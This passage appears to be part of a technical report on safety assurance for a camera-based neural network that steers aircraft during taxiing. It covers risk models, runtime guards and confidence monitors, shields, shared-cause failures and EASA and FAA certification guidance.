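The mirror-image route on the left has a probability of about 0.00006, so nearly all the risk over three moves is on the right. TaxiNet's average accuracy doesn't show this difference. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain it.

Many of the network's errors do no harm in this model. The network puts only 36% of images from the far right in the correct class, but another 40% go in the neighbouring class, and the controller gives the same command for both classes. Two errors can also cancel each other out. If the network wrongly classifies a centred, straight aircraft as right of the line and pointing left, the controller still gives the correct command, which is to go straight.

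The chain also treats the errors on successive moves as independent once the aircraft's class is known. In the example, a shadow or other cause that made the controller fail to turn back once could easily make it fail again. If it always did, the last probability would be 1 instead of 0.17, and the risk would rise from 0.9% to 5.3%. The chain likewise treats errors in CTE and HE as independent, although one misleading marking could cause both.

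### The calculated risk with and without a guard

The guard is the pass/fail check on neuron values mentioned earlier. If an image fails, the system takes another reading, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. To model the guard, Păsăreanu and colleagues recalculated the confusion matrix using only the images that passed.

The table gives the risks calculated from the published transition probabilities for an aircraft that starts on the centreline. The aircraft needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. A chain of length 30 has 29 moves, and PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to analyse it.

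| Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns past 35 degrees within 3 moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 moves | About 21% | About 14% |
| Turns past 35 degrees within 29 moves | About 25% | About 13% |

The guard more than halves the risk of leaving the taxiway over three moves but reduces it by only about a third over 29 moves. Even with the guard, more than a quarter of the 29-move runs end in one of the two failures.

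These risks come from a very coarse model, so they are a poor guide to how often a real aircraft would leave the pavement. Each sideways move in the model covers a whole CTE class, or 3.2 metres. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second and pointing 23 degrees away from the line would take about 1.6 seconds to move that far. A camera taking ten images per second would capture around 16 in that time, but the model uses only one. The real risk would be lower if errors changed from image to image, because the controller could correct most of them within a single move, but it could be higher if errors lasted longer than a move.

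The transition probabilities are also estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn this uncertainty into confidence intervals for the risk. FACT starts from the counts in the confusion matrix, derives a formula for the risk and searches for its lowest and highest plausible values. With a time limit of two hours, it could only handle chains up to length four. Such a chain allows three moves, the fewest in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway. There are therefore no intervals for runs of realistic length.

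Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out every transition that never occurred in the data to get even that far. For example, TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the interval analysis treats this error as impossible. By the rule for clean tests, its true rate could still be about 0.14%. The researchers could include such transitions only for the unguarded heading risk and a chain of length three, where including them made very little difference.

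Engineers can also simulate whole runs and treat each one as a single sample. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, give a formula for the number of samples this requires:

N ≥ (1/Δ) × e/(e − 1) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

Here Δ is the allowed failure rate and 1 − β is the confidence. In taxiing, engineers could record the largest CTE in each run and use the largest of these N values as the bound. For a failure rate of one in 1,000 and a confidence of 99.9%, N is 12,510. At 30 seconds each, these runs would take about 104 hours of simulated taxiing. This method does not require position classes or assume that errors within a run are independent. However, the runs must be independent of each other, and the bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the simulator.

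### What the guard rejects

Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained the rules from a separate set of 5,554 images. They counted an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than 1 metre in CTE or 5 degrees in HE. One rule combined eight conditions and applied to 755 images, all with wrong estimates. For the guard, they kept only the rules that applied to many images.

The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images and passed the other 9,125 (82.1%). The share of images in the correct CTE class rose from 62.4% to 65.8%, and the share in the correct HE class rose from 70.0% to 76%. The effect differed greatly between classes.

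| True class | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rejected images | Rejected although correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTE far left | 25.4% | 30.3% | 68 | 1 |
| CTE left | 36.8% | 43.9% | 525 | 41 |
| CTE centre | 84.2% | 90.9% | 899 | 546 |
| CTE right (class 2) | 65.8% | 62.8% | 407 | 353 |
| CTE far right | 35.6% | 42.2% | 115 | 7 |
| HE left | 95.7% | 95.5% | 110 | 108 |
| HE straight | 67.5% | 72.7% | 1,497 | 723 |
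| HE right | 51.6% | 63.2% | 376 | 9 |

In CTE class 2, which covers positions from 1.6 to 4.8 metres to the right of the line, the guard made the network less accurate. Of the 407 images the guard rejected there, the network had classified 353 correctly. The guard did much better for aircraft pointing right, where the network had classified the heading correctly in only 9 of the 376 rejected images. This is probably the main reason the guard reduces the risk of leaving the taxiway, because the most likely way for the aircraft to leave it depends on the network missing a right heading.

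The published counts contain two small inconsistencies. One entry is printed as 2,984, but the row total requires 2,894, the figure used here. The CTE rows for the guarded network also add up to 9,094 images instead of 9,125, so the number of CTE rejections in the table may be up to 31 too high. Even if all 31 missing images belonged to class 2 and were correctly classified, accuracy in that class would still have fallen, to 63.2%.

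Rejecting an image that the network classified correctly isn't necessarily a false alarm, because the rules are designed to detect errors in metres and degrees. If the aircraft is 2 metres to the right of the line and the network estimates 4 metres, both values belong to class 2, but the error is twice the 1-metre limit. Conversely, an estimate of 1.7 metres for a true CTE of 1.5 metres is in the wrong class, although it is off by only 20 centimetres. The guard may also reject an image because the heading estimate is wrong, even if the CTE estimate is correct.

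The rules tend to reject estimates with larger errors. The average error was 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees over all images, and 1.07 metres and 6.39 degrees over the accepted ones, so the rejected estimates were wrong by about 1.7 metres and 14.6 degrees on average. But the averages for the accepted images are still above the 1-metre and 5-degree limits, so the guard must have accepted many estimates that were wrong by its own standard.

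A guard trained on class errors would fit the Markov chain better. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention this option, along with rules for recognising correct estimates instead of wrong ones.

### Ten failed checks in a row

In the model, each reading fails the check with a probability of 0.179, whatever happened to the reading before. The probability of ten failures in a row is therefore

0.179¹⁰ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁸

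or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the very low chance of aborting as evidence that the fail-safe mechanism works well.

This figure holds only if the failures are independent. If dirt on the lens makes one image fail, it will almost certainly make the next nine fail too. If this happened on only one taxi run in 10,000, dirt alone would cause ten failures in a row about 3,000 times as often as the model predicts for a single set of readings.

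Milder dependence has a similar effect. Suppose the check fails on 95% of images along a tenth of the route, where the pavement has been repaired, and on 9.3% everywhere else. The average is still 17.9%, but the probability of ten failures in a row at a randomly chosen point is now about 6%:

0.1 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

Engineers need to record sequences of images and count how often one failure follows another, because a more accurate average failure rate would not reveal this.

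Aborting is the right response to a dirty lens, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note that repeated failures could indicate a serious sensor fault or bad weather. But the model underestimates how often runs will be aborted, so an operator could expect almost no aborted runs and get many.

Dependence can also make the guard less safe. The model assumes that a second reading gives the network a fresh chance of a good image. If the cause of the failure is still in view, an image that passes may have the same defect as the rejected ones and only just satisfy the rules. The aircraft also keeps moving between readings, although the model treats it as stationary until an image passes. Ten readings at ten per second take one second, during which the aircraft from the braking example would move 0.87 metres sideways without any new steering command.

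### Predicting a violation two seconds ahead

The Markov chain gives one risk for the whole system, calculated before the system goes into operation. The 2020 Bayesian model of Asaadi and colleagues instead updates during the run the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line. They point out that the aircraft can stray too far from the line even when the network estimates CTE accurately.

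Seven of the model's nine CTE ranges lie within the 2-metre limit, and adding their probabilities gives the chance that the aircraft meets the requirement. In one published example, this chance was about 95%. The model uses the network's previous estimates as well as the current image, because the controller acted on those estimates.

To look ahead, the model repeats the calculation without new images for six steps of 0.33 seconds, or about two seconds. Asaadi and colleagues based this period on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit, given the runway's width and the maximum taxiing speed. The predictions correctly become less certain with each step.

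The system turns the probability that the aircraft is more than 2 metres from the line into a command to continue, slow down or stop. The industrial partner's engineers used their judgement to set the alarm threshold at 30%, balancing the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often. An aircraft with a 29% chance of being more than 2 metres from the line would therefore continue. At that distance it still has some room to correct its path, but the threshold would be far too permissive if the pavement ended there.

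The model did better than the perception network in all the published comparisons of networks trained on afternoon images and tested in the morning.

| Test conditions | Violations recognised by the network | False alarms from the network | Violations recognised by the model | False alarms from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
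| Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 13% | 100% | 0% |

Asaadi and colleagues don't report how many images or violations lie behind these percentages, so the perfect scores don't establish how low the true error rates are. The percentages also measure whether the model recognised the aircraft's position at the time, not how accurate its two-second predictions were. The researchers say the validation was not exhaustive and are only "cautiously optimistic" about the model.

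Unlike the guard, the Bayesian model links the aircraft's positions over time. But if it treats each image as independent evidence, twenty images of the same pale seam could make it more certain of the wrong position. The outlier flag would help only if its detector classified the seam as unusual.

### Checks derived from worst-case perception

All the calculations so far depend on measured error rates, which may not hold in new conditions. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid this dependence in their other 2023 paper, on assumption generation, by assuming that the perception network can output anything at any time. They then work out which sequences of outputs would be safe.

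The simplest version has three CTE classes, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line, and three HE classes, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. A program combines the controller with a model of the aircraft's movement and finds every sequence of estimates that could lead the aircraft off the taxiway or its HE past 35 degrees. The remaining sequences form the "weakest assumption", the least restrictive condition on the network that keeps the system safe. A monitor can check this condition from the estimates alone, without the image or a confidence score.

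Suppose the aircraft is centred and straight, but an estimate makes the controller turn right. In the model, this takes the aircraft into the right-hand class, pointing right. The only safe command is then a left turn. Three of the nine possible estimates produce a left turn, and the monitor aborts the run if the network outputs any of the other six. An incorrect estimate can still be safe. For example, if the network's estimate is that the aircraft is centred and pointing right, the position is wrong but the controller still turns left.

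The monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the model aircraft can reach without failing. It can track the aircraft because the starting position is known, each estimate leads to a known command, and each command always moves the model aircraft in the same way. In effect, it calculates the position by dead reckoning. On a real taxiway, wind, tyre slip or a slow steering response could move the aircraft away from the calculated position, and the proof of safety would no longer apply.

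The monitor stays small even with finer classes. With 101 CTE classes, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds to generate. PRISM confirmed that the model with the monitor never reaches either failure.

The drawback is that many runs abort. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of aborting approaches 1 as a run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. With the transition probabilities they publish for TaxiNet and three classes of cross-track error, about 8% of runs would abort by the second estimate and about half by the tenth. Developers can use the abort probability to judge whether a network is accurate enough to work with the monitor.

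The same analysis produces requirements for the network that don't involve sequences, so engineers can test them on single labelled images. One is that when the aircraft is in the right-hand class and pointing right, the network must give one of the three estimates that lead to a left turn. Errors that do not affect safety do not violate this requirement. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was using these requirements to help specify what the network must do.

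### Steering only where every possible position allows it

Aborting after one unsafe estimate discards information about how uncertain the network was. Scarbro and colleagues instead use the conformal sets described under calibration. A component called a shield permits only steering actions that are safe for every position and heading in the set.

The shield is built in advance, assuming perfect perception. For each action in each state, PRISM calculates the probability of failure within the next five moves, assuming later actions are chosen to minimize it. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most λ, which was 10%, 20% or 30% in the experiments. The model includes a small chance that wind or a steering fault makes the aircraft turn when it was commanded to go straight.

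Suppose the network places the aircraft on the far right of the taxiway with high confidence but estimates its heading with low confidence. The table shows which actions avoid immediate failure in this case under the Markov chain's movement rules.

| Possible heading | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Right | Turn left |
| Straight | Turn left, go straight |
| Left | Go straight, turn right |

If the set contains only the right and straight headings, the aircraft may turn left. If it contains all three, no action is safe for every heading, and the aircraft is stuck. Scarbro and colleagues leave the response to other parts of the system, which could take another image, stop the aircraft or call an operator.

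They tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot4, the small wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. They used 60% of the 5,500 images for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. With coverage targets of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, they calculated the outcome of runs of up to 30 moves for three ways of choosing among the permitted actions: at random, always the safest, and always the worst.

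The shield generally made failures less likely than a shield that used a single estimate. A higher coverage target reduced failures further but enlarged the sets, so the robot more often got stuck with no permitted action. At 95% coverage, the robot completed more runs than with the single-estimate shield, even though that shield never left it stuck. At the higher targets it completed fewer, because it was very likely to get stuck. A stricter λ also increased the number of stuck runs. Some of the reduction in failures therefore came from ending runs early.

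Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the risk of a whole run for a shield with perfect perception. If the aircraft starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n moves is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 10%, the bound on the risk is 41% for five moves and 96% for 30, so it guarantees almost nothing over a run of realistic length. To limit the risk to 1% over 30 moves, λ would have to be about 0.03%, and the shield would permit far fewer actions. The proof doesn't cover a network that makes errors, and Scarbro and colleagues leave that case to future work.

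Misses also add up over a run, because the coverage target applies to single images. If misses were independent, all 30 sets in a run would contain the true state in 21% of runs at 95% coverage and in 86% at 99.5% coverage. One miss doesn't necessarily cause a failure, because the permitted action may still be safe, but a seam that stays in view could cause several misses in a row.

Using the shield also changes the images the network receives. The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded aircraft spends more time in some positions than others, so the coverage guarantee may no longer hold. Scarbro and colleagues propose running the shielded system in simulation, collecting new calibration images from those runs and repeating the process, but they have not yet shown that this restores the guarantee.

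## Whether a model's own confidence can justify relying on it

The case for letting an aircraft act on an estimate because its confidence score is high has five premises:

1. In tests, the score separates right estimates from wrong ones.
2. Operation resembles the tests, or the system detects that it doesn't.
3. The monitor does not miss the same cases that defeat the network.
4. The fallback is safe and starts in time.
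5. The evidence reaches the failure rate that the hazard requires.

All five conditions must hold, because a well-calibrated score doesn't help if braking leaves the aircraft in front of a landing airliner, and a safe fallback is useless if no alarm triggers it.

### From the test images to the taxiway

Confidence scores can separate right estimates from wrong ones, though often weakly. SCOD did this about as well as an ensemble on simulated taxiing images, but the three landing monitors that Dario and colleagues combined still accepted many wrong detections. Rules about neuron values are also hard to explain. Experts derive a conventional safety monitor's rule, such as a speed limit, from a hazard analysis. Rules about neuron values aren't derived this way, and Dario and colleagues call them opaque and uninformative for system safety. Engineers can show that such a rule worked on the test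 images without being able to explain why it should work on others.

One reply is to make the claim about the output instead, such as "When the monitor accepts an estimate, the CTE is within 0.5 metres of the true value." Engineers can test this claim and compare the 0.5 metres with the distance to the pavement edge, whatever computation produced the score. But the test supports the claim in operation only if the images there are like those in the test.

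Nobody can promise to detect every departure from the test conditions. As Dario and colleagues point out, engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions. A monitor can compare the weather, the time and the aircraft's position with the operational design domain (ODD), but a taxiway with the pale seam is within the ODD, so this check would not flag it.

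Engineers can respond by narrowing the ODD until they can inspect all of it, though the system then works in fewer places. If they seek approval for only three taxiways at one airport, they can test every metre, and afterwards the system only has to detect changes. Some information about changes can come from sources other than the camera. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes an experimental Boeing taxiing system in which the pilots must keep up to date with notices about temporary changes at the airport, and also decide whether conditions suit the system. A notice about resurfacing could lead them to steer by hand on that taxiway before the camera photographed the seam.

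### When the network and the monitor fail together

Let a perception failure be a series of wrong estimates that would take the aircraft off the pavement if nothing intervened. Suppose this happens on one taxi run in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of such failures. The rate of undetected failures is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

If a shared cause makes the monitor miss half of them, the rate is

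1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

which is 50 times as high. The network is no worse than before, and a test that left out the shared cause would still put the monitor's miss rate at 1%.

The multiplication is correct as long as the second number is the miss rate for the failures that occur in service. Let c be the share of failures whose cause always defeats the monitor too. If the monitor misses 1% of the others, its overall miss rate is

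c + (1 − c) × 0.01

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Overall miss rate | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1 run in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 run in 50,000 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 1 run in 9,200 |
| 49.5% | 50% | 1 run in 2,000 |

If one perception failure in 100 has a cause that also makes the monitor miss it, the risk of an undetected failure doubles. If 10% of failures have such a cause, reducing the monitor's miss rate for all other failures from 1% to 0.1% only lowers the rate of undetected failures from 1 run in 9,200 to 1 in 9,900.

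Engineers could measure the miss rate on natural failures. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 300 failures without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%. At one failure per 1,000 runs, collecting them would take about 300,000 runs, as many as it would take to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 100,000 directly.

Testing the network and the monitor separately requires fewer runs only if engineers provoke failures, for example by simulating rain. They could then test the network on 3,000 runs and the monitor on 300 provoked failures. This reduction depends entirely on the provoked failures resembling natural ones, and engineers can't deliberately provoke a failure whose cause they haven't thought of.

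The best way to guard against errors with a shared cause is to use evidence from a different source. A position estimate based on GPS velocity does not depend on the camera, so the seam cannot directly distort it. When engineers duplicate a function for reliability, EASA asks them to take particular care that the duplication works, for example by checking that the two items' errors are uncorrelated.

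A second, independent visual check is harder to build. Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex vision tasks. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists perception in poor visibility among problems that conventional engineering can't readily solve or that machine learning can handle more efficiently. Following a painted line is simpler than most vision tasks, and Collins Aerospace did it with conventional edge detection. But an edge detector can also follow a pale seam, so changing the algorithm protects less than changing the sensor.

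### The required failure rate

A stop is safe only from some positions and speeds. The controller that Sinha and colleagues built largely solves this problem by keeping a safe stop possible, provided the alarm comes in time. The crew could be the fallback instead, but EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, training and means of recovery.

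Undetected failures must be rarer when their consequences are more severe. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance AMC 25.1309 and its American counterpart link the severity of a failure to a maximum average probability per flight hour. Engineers also assign a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous their work must be. The last column applies the 3/n rule, assuming one taxi run per flight hour, as on a two-hour flight with a run at each end.

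| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum rate per flight hour | Assurance level | Runs without an undetected failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion |

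Leaving the pavement has no fixed severity class in this table. The applicant assesses what would happen to the particular aircraft in its intended operation. Rolling slowly onto firm grass might be major, while hitting another aircraft or a ditch could be hazardous or catastrophic. Severity also depends heavily on speed. EASA's description of the Boeing system gives normal taxiing limits of 30 knots, or 10 knots in turns. An aircraft has nine times as much kinetic energy at 30 knots as at 10, and at a landing speed of 70 metres per second it has about 20 times as much as at 30 knots. A runway excursion after touchdown will therefore usually belong in a more severe class than one from a taxiway.

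In the earlier example, an undetected failure rate of 1 run in 100,000 just meets the limit for a major failure. With the shared cause, the rate rises to 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the limit for a major failure and 5,000 times the limit for a hazardous one.

Collecting the evidence is feasible for the major class. An airline could run the network and monitor in the background while pilots steer, then compare the estimates with an accurate reference position. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making ten taxi runs a day, would complete 300,000 runs in 300 days. Collecting enough evidence for the hazardous class would take the same fleet about 82 years, and retraining the network would restart the count.

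Conventional aviation software doesn't have to pass such a test. EASA's concept paper explains that safety assessments usually assign random failure rates only to hardware, and rely on a disciplined development process to make software errors sufficiently unlikely. That process doesn't fit a perception network, so engineers have to find other evidence.

### How much safety credit the score deserves

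Engineers give a monitor safety credit when they lower the calculated risk of an accident to account for the errors it catches. A system can use a confidence score without this credit. For example, it could slow the aircraft whenever the score is low, while engineers assume in the safety case that the monitor misses every error. Researchers and engineers disagree on how much credit is justified.

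The most permissive position is to calibrate the score and rely on it as part of a guarantee for the whole system. Sinha and colleagues do this with their autoencoder, and Valentin and colleagues propose using predicted uncertainty to determine whether a vision system is available during landing. This position allows a camera-only aircraft, in which the score alone determines when to abandon the network and brake.

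The argument for relying on a model's own confidence is stronger than the independence calculation suggests. Sinha and colleagues measure how often the monitor misses real perception faults over entire runs, so they don't have to assume that it fails independently of the network. If something in the calibration runs causes both to fail, the measured miss rate already includes those failures. But the rate doesn't account for shared causes that are absent from those runs.

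A more cautious approach is to use the network's confidence to keep the aircraft operating and independent, verified monitors to keep it safe. The Collins team designed its system along these lines, with position monitors for safety and a network-confidence monitor to allow a return to normal operation. The neural network can steer, but a high confidence score can't cancel a position monitor's alarm.

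It is hard to find a position source that is accurate enough. Suppose the wheels reach the edge at a CTE of 5 metres, a satellite position may be wrong by 3 metres, and the aircraft moves 1.45 metres sideways while braking, as in the earlier example. That leaves 0.55 metres, so the monitor would have to brake whenever the measured CTE exceeded 0.55 metres. A monitor this coarse would suit a wide runway but would cause frequent stops on a narrow taxiway.

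The third position gives the score no safety credit. Conventional certification comes close to this, because a network's confidence in its own output isn't evidence that developers built the software correctly. One permitted design keeps a pilot steering while the system records or displays the score. In another, the safety case assumes that the network can output anything. Păsăreanu and colleagues built a monitor on that assumption, which led to many aborted runs. Refusing all credit protects against overconfidence in the score, but it also discards evidence, since many scores help detect some errors.

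The shared-cause calculation supports using the Collins approach wherever an independent position source is accurate enough. Where there is no such source, engineers have to choose between a calibrated guarantee that may not cover the most dangerous causes of failure and a system that leaves a pilot responsible for noticing them.

### What EASA's guidance asks for

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is non-binding early guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. Its overall standard is that AI should pose no more risk than an equivalent traditional system.

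The paper allows an application to estimate the uncertainty of its outputs, and these estimates may feed monitors that contribute to the safety case. However, it treats noise and gaps in training differently. Engineers should reduce noise as far as practical, assess its effect on the whole system, and account for it without compromising safety. They should address gaps in training through "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training process and the resulting model. A high confidence score in operation therefore can't replace evidence that the training images covered the ODD.

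Some inputs will still fall outside the ODD, for example because a sensor fails or conditions change. EASA expects both monitors that detect this and functions that keep the aircraft safe. According to the paper, checking the limits is much harder for images than for a few simple measurements, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is one possible technique.

One of the paper's examples is a visual landing system by the Swiss company Daedalean. It estimates both uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from gaps in training. When it detects an out-of-distribution input or estimates high uncertainty, it disables its outputs, so the pilot can't use its assistance.

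The Boeing taxiing example relies more on people. The crew member who would normally steer instead monitors the system and can override it at any time. This makes the crew responsible for safety, even when a pilot may have too little time to intervene.

For systems whose safety case needs numbers, EASA wants engineers to turn the network's performance into a conservative estimate of its failure rate. The suggested approach includes these steps:

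1. List the ways in which the AI component can fail, and choose a performance measure that reflects the hazard.
2. Measure the error on the development data and add an allowance for the generalisation gap, the difference between that error and the error expected in operation.
3. Calculate how later processing, such as filtering the estimates over time, changes the probability of each failure.
4. Find the parts of the ODD where errors are unusually large, and restrict or redesign the system there.

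The paper notes that such error estimates are averages. The fourth step matters because a low average error rate can hide a high error rate in the rain. The paper also acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

Until EASA has more experience, it will accept only applications whose AI components contain no items at assurance levels A or B. It also rules out lowering the level of any item inside an AI component. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes assign two items a lower level because each backs up the other. They couldn't do this for a perception network and a neural monitor in the same AI component. The restrictions appear to allow the Collins approach, in which conventional monitors outside the AI component are assigned the higher level.

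### Rules and standards still in preparation

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the proposal responds to requirements in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and should maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as technology-neutral and says their concerns include transparency, human oversight and safety over the life cycle.

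The public comment period ended in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that responses to the comments were still pending. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Makers of taxiing systems therefore have no final European rule that sets an acceptable miss rate for their confidence monitors.

In June 2026, the agency also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. EASA (2026) says it adds advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. Without a pilot, the monitor and its automatic fallback would have to handle failures that a crew might otherwise notice.

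The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours an incremental approach and separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn afterwards. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so an applicant can't use it as a standard for approval. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says both regulators are still developing guidance. It also says engineers must identify when a model's confidence drops and show that these limits don't create unacceptable risks. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 US research project, also finds that how to certify such systems remains uncertain.

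Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing a more detailed process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report that month. EUROCAE aims to publish a supporting document for users of the standard, also still a draft, by the end of June 2027.

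Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, interpret existing certification guidance as requiring supervision of environmental conditions during operation and a check that these match the training distribution. This would make some form of monitor mandatory, but it wouldn't determine how much credit the monitor deserves.

### Updating an assurance case in operation

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For taxiing, the top claim might be that the aircraft stays on the pavement, and the five premises would support it. Engineers usually write the case before the system enters service, so a later change in the system's surroundings can make an accepted argument wrong.

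In a dynamic assurance case, information gathered during operation can change the assessment. Asaadi and colleagues distinguish updates during a run, when the system recalculates the probability that a claim holds and acts on the result, from revisions to the written argument. They think it makes more sense to revise the argument between missions because it has to convince people.

"Runtime Confidence Estimation for Neural Perception in Aircraft Taxiing" uses a Bayesian model to give the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. It treats this as a reliability claim, distinct from the safety claim that the aircraft doesn't leave the runway.

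Asaadi and colleagues designed the model to spread its probability evenly across its nine CTE ranges when its observations differ from the data used to build it. Seven of those ranges lie within the 2-metre limit, so an even spread would put the probability of being outside the limit at 2/9, or 22%, which is below the 30% alarm threshold. Unless the image or another input changed the result, a model with no useful information would not trigger the alarm, and the aircraft would continue. Engineers could prevent this with a separate alarm for probabilities that are spread too evenly.

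The confidence model also needs evidence to support it. Asaadi and colleagues leave verification of its software to future work, and they had difficulty getting enough useful data. A complete case would have to show that the probabilities remain accurate in every condition the aircraft may meet, that the software calculates them correctly, and that the system reacts in time.

EASA wants engineers to record data in service that can reveal a loss of safety margin or a false design assumption. They should also define measures, target values, alarm thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. Suppose the monitor rejected 0.5% of images in tests, and engineers set a limit of 1% over any week. If it rejects 3% in a week at one airport, the claim that operation resembles the tests no longer holds there, and the operator could suspend automated taxiing until engineers find the cause. A steady 0.5%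 doesn't prove that the claim still holds, because the monitor might not reject images of a pale seam.

Updating the rate of undetected failures requires runs in which engineers can establish the aircraft's true position afterwards. If they start with no preference for any failure rate, n checked runs with k undetected failures give an expected rate of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 3,000 checked runs without an undetected failure, the estimated chance of one on the next run is about 1 in 3,000. Another 10,000 runs would lower the estimate to about 1 in 13,000 if none had an undetected failure, or to 1 in 6,500 if one did. These figures assume independent runs under unchanged conditions.

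Runs without a reference position can't count towards n, however high their confidence scores were. If engineers counted a run as successful because the network's confidence scores stayed high, they would be using the scores as evidence of their own reliability. A thousand runs past the pale seam would raise the calculated confidence in the system, even though the network got the aircraft's position wrong each time. The landing example in EASA's concept paper avoids this circularity by recording the output of dissimilar sensors for comparison. An aircraft that taxis by camera would need similar records from a source that the seam doesn't affect.
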